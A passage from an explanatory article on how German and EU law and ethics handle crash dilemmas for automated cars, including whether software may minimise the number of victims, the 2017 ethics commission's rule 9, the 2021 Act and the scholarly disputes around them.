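Hilgendorf replied that a car which drives straight into somebody kills that person by an act, since otherwise most injuries in road traffic would count as the results of mere omissions. Similarly, a marksman who hits his target has done more than fail to miss. This is convincing, but it makes the roadside case harder for him. If driving on means actively killing three people, he needs a strong reason to prefer it to killing one. His reason is that swerving redistributes danger, which gives the car's existing course much the same importance that Joerden gives to omissions. The existing course is also not always obvious, since a car on a bend has to steer just to stay in its lane.

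### Can the law require an unlawful act?

If Hilgendorf is right, the pilot who chooses the village does what the law demands and still acts unlawfully. Joerden had criticized a similar combination in Hans Welzel's original article on the switchman. Welzel wrote that the switchman must divert the train and yet incurs guilt by doing so. To readers who found this inconsistent, he offered the remark that moral life is not a mathematical equation that works out without a remainder. Joerden argued that one can consistently call the act required only if one also accepts that it is justified, in which case there is no guilt. His criticism applies with more force to Hilgendorf, who gives the pilot a legal duty as well as a moral one.

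One can defend Hilgendorf by comparing his rule with other duties to limit damage. A man who is going to break an appointment should at least call to cancel it, though calling does not make it right to break the appointment. But he could have kept it, whereas the pilot cannot avoid killing somebody. It seems unfair to call the pilot a wrongdoer when every alternative was forbidden. Hilgendorf's best answer draws on his suggestion that lawyers should begin with the victim and his fundamental rights, at least where a machine causes the death. "Wrong" then describes what happened to the victim and need not imply that anyone should have acted differently. This removes most of the paradox, but it also makes "unlawful" mean less than it usually does in criminal law.

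Manufacturers are in an easier position than the pilot because they act long before the accident. Hilgendorf relies on the doctrine of permitted risk, under which someone who creates a risk for a greater benefit is not negligent if they take all reasonable care. A manufacturer may therefore install software that keeps harm as low as possible, although a death the software later causes is still a wrong. The commission took the same view when it compared such software with airbags.

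Joerden did not accept that permitted risk covers software that would steer into the child on the pavement. His standard example of the doctrine is a fireman who throws a child from the fifth floor of a burning house because the child has no other chance. The fireman takes the risk to save that same child, whereas the car would kill one person to save others. Joerden also thought that the programmer's conduct went beyond negligence, because the programmer knows that someone may die and accepts it. A man who plants a time bomb cannot plead that he did not know who would be passing when it went off. Hilgendorf saw no intent to injure, because manufacturers do not know when or where the accidents will happen or who the victims will be. The bomb example shows that not knowing the victim's identity is not enough to exclude intent. But the comparison does not show that the programming is unlawful,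 because the bomber creates a danger that benefits nobody, unlike a manufacturer whose software reduces deaths. It also has less force against Hilgendorf than against people who would allow the swerve, because he would not let the car steer into the child either.

Two other contributors to the volume concentrated on who might be liable. Frank Peter Schuster replied to Joerden from the manufacturers' point of view. Franzke (2018), who reviewed the volume, noted that both men drew parallels with the switchman case, which Welzel devised mainly to illustrate the dilemma of doctors in the Nazi euthanasia programme. According to Susanne Beck, a criminal lawyer in Hanover, Schuster examined in detail how such a decision can be justified or excused in certain circumstances. If he meant that killing the smaller number can be justified, he disagreed with Hilgendorf, who allows only an excuse.

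Beck was more cautious than Hilgendorf about permitted risk. She thought society had not yet accepted any general level of risk for decisions that programmers make in advance, though she expected one to develop. Until then, in her view, programmers must avoid situations that require such decisions as far as possible, but may not leave the decision open. She wanted courts to be reluctant to punish, but she also wanted developers to be reluctant to create dangers they cannot control. Hilgendorf also thought society would have to decide by public debate which risks to permit. He proposed that a state authority under democratic supervision examine collision software before manufacturers could put it on the market.

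## How commentators and lawmakers handled the open point

Commentators have read the commission's position on the number of victims in four ways: as permission to minimize it, as a ban on doing so, as a contradiction, and as an open question. Lawmakers have not settled the disagreement. In 2021 the German parliament wrote the ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics into law, but that law does not address the number of victims, and neither do the EU's rules.

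### Permission, ban, contradiction or open question

Hermann Winner, who headed automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt, was one of three experts who commented on the report in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017). He complained that engineers could hardly derive any concrete programming instructions from the rules, but he welcomed that the commission "at least" considered it permissible to program cars to reduce the number of personal injuries. Section 1.6 supports him where it lets software minimize the number of people injured or killed. But his word *zulässig* (permissible) is firmer than the report's *kann vertretbar sein* (may be justifiable), and he did not mention the condition of equal risk.

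The other two experts did not discuss the allowance. Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center asked what engineers should conclude from dilemmas that have no right solution. Raúl Rojas, a computer scientist at the Free University of Berlin, hoped that fewer accidents would keep dilemmas from arising, since a computer should not weigh whether person A or person B becomes the victim.

*What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on using public opinion to determine how an AI perceives the world, describes rule 9 as "a clear prohibition" on offsetting victims. The ban indeed has no exception, and in section 1.6 the members called every killing by an autonomous vehicle a wrong. But if the ban covered all counting of victims, the next sentence of rule 9 would allow what the commission had just forbidden. The commission would hardly have needed to hedge this allowance if it covered only the uncontroversial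 cases in which a car can spare some people without hitting anyone else.

Kirchmair believes that the members "could not agree on a consistent explanation" for rule 9. He points to section 1.6, where the argument shifts from the judgment on hijacked aircraft to the possible exception for people already in danger. The passages contradict each other only if they concern the same cases, but Kirchmair is right that the commission did not explain how they fit together.

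*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a well-known online game about crash dilemmas, says that rule 9 "does not take a clear stance" on whether and when cars should sacrifice the few to spare the many. The hedged wording and the commission's admitted lack of consensus support this reading, and it fits the case of the three children well. But it is too broad for cases in which the car would have to swerve into somebody who was safe, because the commission rejected such sacrifices.

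Von Ungern-Sternberg combines two of the readings. She writes that the members disagreed specifically about the role of casualty numbers, but she also cites their eventual wording as support for letting software take those numbers into account. Her account ties the disagreement more closely to this permission than the German text of section 1.6 suggests.

### The government's response in 2017

The federal government replied nine weeks after the commission presented its report. In Bundestag paper 18/13500, it listed the bans on distinguishing by personal features, offsetting victims and sacrificing uninvolved people (Bundesregierung 2017). It then wrote that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "could" be defensible under these "narrow conditions". This tied the allowance to the bans more closely than the commission's rule 9, which only states them side by side. But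 the government left out equal risk, the condition on which the commission's justification depends.

The government repeated the commission's call for further study and promised to continue examining dilemma scenarios in more depth. It also promised to create the conditions for a public institution to accompany this work, but did not name an institution or set a deadline. It is unclear whether the government ever commissioned the in-depth studies the commission had suggested.

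In its plans for legislation, the government wanted to make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. It listed three: cars must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing personal injury always takes precedence over preventing damage to property, and nobody may classify people by personal features. It left out the allowance for reducing the number of injuries and the ban on offsetting victims against one another. Parliament later made much the same selection.

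### Von Ungern-Sternberg's argument for counting

In her 2019 article, von Ungern-Sternberg asked whether a car may swerve to avoid four pedestrians crossing the road if swerving would very probably kill one person on the pavement. She observed that counting victims is taboo in the German debate, and that the Constitutional Court and many criminal lawyers would rather let events take their course. She objected that this is also a decision against the people in the car's path, and noted that in other areas society uses politics and technology to overcome misfortune instead of accepting it as fate.

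Her main argument is that permission to shoot down an aircraft directly curtails the passengers' right to life, whereas a crash rule distributes the risks of driving so as to protect as many lives as possible. She considers such a rule a legitimate way for the state to fulfil its duty to protect life. She also thinks it does not violate human dignity, because it favours no particular kind of person and chance determines whether someone is in the larger or the smaller group. She adds that doctors try to save as many people as possible after a disaster, and that the law of war takes the expected number of civilian deaths into account.

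However, group size is not purely a matter of chance, since some people usually travel alone. The comparison with doctors also fits the three children better than it fits the pedestrian on the pavement, because the doctors' patients are all already in danger. Her example is a sacrifice by the commission's standards, so the wording she quotes in support does not cover it.

Von Ungern-Sternberg concluded that the constitution permits minimizing casualties but does not require it. Lawmakers could instead choose a random generator, or let the car hit whoever had broken a traffic rule. They could also forbid cars from leaving their lane or the road in a dilemma, so that people on the pavement would be about as safe from them as from a train on its rails. She wanted parliament to decide, because criminal liability was unsettled and manufacturers had an incentive to protect their own customers.

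Even a parliament that chose to minimize victims would still have to decide how to weigh the severity of a harm against its probability, which can't be done by counting the people involved. Von Ungern-Sternberg asked, for example, whether a 50% risk of a serious injury such as brain damage is worse than a 10% risk of death.

### The Act of 2021

The German Act on Autonomous Driving came into force in July 2021 and allows cars to drive themselves within designated operating areas. A human supervisor must be able to deactivate them remotely. Under section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act, each car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

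1. It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can only choose which of several legal interests to harm, such as life or property, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering human life whatever it does, it must not weight lives by personal characteristics.

None of these clauses mentions the number of victims. The wording arguably allows a car to count victims, since three deaths are more harm than one and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic. But a general duty to reduce harm is a weak basis for deciding who dies, and courts would have to interpret it in light of the judgment on hijacked aircraft. Hölzer (2025) listed the same three requirements when he compared the Act with international rules in *Enter Technico* in December 2025, so the gap lasted at least until then.

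Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, thought it plausible that the Act "follows a Kantian perspective" on the number of people hit, given the commission's position and the Constitutional Court's rulings against offsetting lives. They still wanted a clear statement to guide developers and users, and wanted it to come from the public sector because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide. They did not consider the matter urgent yet, since the Act mainly concerned limited uses in the public sector. They also asked whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a "personal characteristic", a term the Act does not define.

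Lütge had defended reducing casualties as a member of the commission in 2017, so it is striking that he and his co-authors found a Kantian reading plausible. The two positions are compatible if a Kantian perspective rules out only sacrificing people who were safe. But a developer could not then use it to decide whether the car should steer towards one child or towards two.

Kirchmair regards the gap as a failure to regulate. He notes that parliament adopted the ban on personal characteristics from rule 9 but neither prohibited offsetting victims against one another nor required cars to protect as many people as possible. He suggests that the controversy within the commission may be one reason, along with German history, the Kantian tradition and the constitutional guarantee of human dignity. A 2022 government decree added that a car must not put its occupants' lives above those of other people.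 Kirchmair traces this rule to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would prioritize their owners' safety. The decree does not mention the number of people at risk either.

Kirchmair bases his own proposal on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. He argues that it obliges the state to decide on programming that saves the larger group, but neither prohibits nor requires such programming. If the state forbids it, the state lets more people die. If the state requires it, the state becomes responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. If the state does nothing, private companies decide. Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group, perhaps even when the people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

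To justify this, he suggests treating all road users as one danger community whose members do not know which group they will one day be in. Without Hilgendorf's limit to people in danger just before the car's decision, this argument could also justify swerving into the pedestrian on the pavement.

Kirchmair also cites the Finogenov case, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of a potentially lethal gas to end the Moscow theatre siege because the hostages had a real chance of survival. He concedes that the case differs in an important way, since the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered. His argument is more persuasive for countries without Germany's strict constitutional guarantee than for Germany.

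### The disputed evidence on public opinion

Kirchmair supports his position partly with surveys. Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions from players who chose between two outcomes of a crash. Saving more lives was among the three strongest preferences, along with saving humans over animals and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public would strongly support programming that spares the greater number of people, even if no regulation required it.

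The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied in *Life and death decisions* that the game was relatively insensitive to preferences for equality. They objected above all to the findings on personal features such as age and gender, and cited rule 9 as an example of equal treatment. Their own survey let people choose to treat both sides equally.

That survey's findings on whether to save the greater number are now in dispute. Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair reported in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that 81.6% of participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible, while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, checked the survey's supplementary material and believes they reversed the figures. If he is right, the survey undermines what they called perhaps their most important finding. It is also unclear what participants would expect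 an "equal" car to do when one person stands on the left and five on the right. It could choose at random or stay on course, and these policies would kill different numbers of people.

### The European approach

Some of the discussion that the German commission had asked for took place at European level. According to Santoni de Sio's *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021), a task force of member states called for this discussion in September 2017, and the European Commission set up an independent expert group in 2019. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group, and Santoni de Sio was its rapporteur.

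The 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* declines to prescribe an outcome for every dilemma. It says that letting a car actively choose to collide with a specific individual might be impermissible, and that the consequences of the choice would often be very uncertain. It therefore treats dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the report's ethical and legal principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

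The group also proposed a different standard of fairness. The German commission required programming to reduce everyone's risk equally, whereas the European group wanted cars to do more for people who suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road. If cyclists were among them, cars could slow down near them or leave them more space, as long as total harm to other road users did not rise above its present level. This standard is easier to meet than an equal reduction, and it explicitly allows unequal gains. But the present level includes harm caused by human drivers' mistakes, so a car could meet the standard and still treat some people worse than another design would.

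The group's position on minimizing casualties mainly protects manufacturers from blame. A car that had followed every principle would still have to steer left or right if three children jumped into the road. The group would accept either manoeuvre by default, which leaves the engineer without guidance on which one to program.

The EU's binding rules also leave open whether a car should minimize the number of casualties. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or placing occupants' lives above those of people outside. It also requires cars to minimize risks to occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that this could be read as requiring a car to steer towards the smaller group, but the regulation does not mention group size.

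### Are such dilemmas too rare or too uncertain to matter?

Some critics consider the whole question impractical. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot always determine how many people are in front of them, let alone predict who will survive. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other road users may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over or hit an obstacle. He concludes that cars should brake by default until engineers can manage these uncertainties. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate and in his own name.

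Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and is binding in the EU. It allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user in the car's predicted path and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions would normally stop a car from swerving into one person to save others, however many there are. The regulation applies to systems that still need a human ready to take over, but Hölzer argues that this hardly matters moments before a crash, when nobody could take over in time.

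Braking is a sensible default, and it is consistent with the commission's ban on sacrificing people who were safe. It does not help if the brakes fail, or if the car will hit somebody even when it brakes and steers at the same time. Hölzer's argument also depends on the current limits of the technology, so better sensors would weaken it.

Awad and colleagues anticipated the objection that dilemmas are rare, arguing that people need to agree on how to resolve them however seldom they occur. That argument is a little hasty, since the rarer a case is, the less harm a crude rule such as "always brake" can do. Their better reply is that a car has to divide risk between the people around it even when no collision is inevitable.

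Suppose a car passes between a cyclist on its right and three pedestrians on its left. Moving slightly to the right would raise the cyclist's risk of death by two in a billion and lower each pedestrian's by one in a billion. Software that minimizes expected deaths would move right, because the total risk falls by one in a billion, but software that gives priority to the person with the most to lose would not, because the cyclist loses more than any one pedestrian gains. Over a billion such encounters, moving right would kill about two more cyclists and save about three pedestrians.

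No one in this example steers into anybody, so the ban on sacrifice hardly applies, and counting is easier to defend than it is in the case on the pavement. But on every journey, the software still has to either add up the risks to different people or leave them separate. Kirchmair examined the EU's rules on such decisions with Leon Sütfeld and Joshua Bronson, who presented the results at a seminar announced in SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They argued that lawmakers had written the rules for human readers, and that engineers can translate them into code in so many ways that the rules do not meaningfully limit what a car does. A manufacturer can therefore give the cyclist's risk more or less weight than the pedestrians' without clearly breaking a rule.
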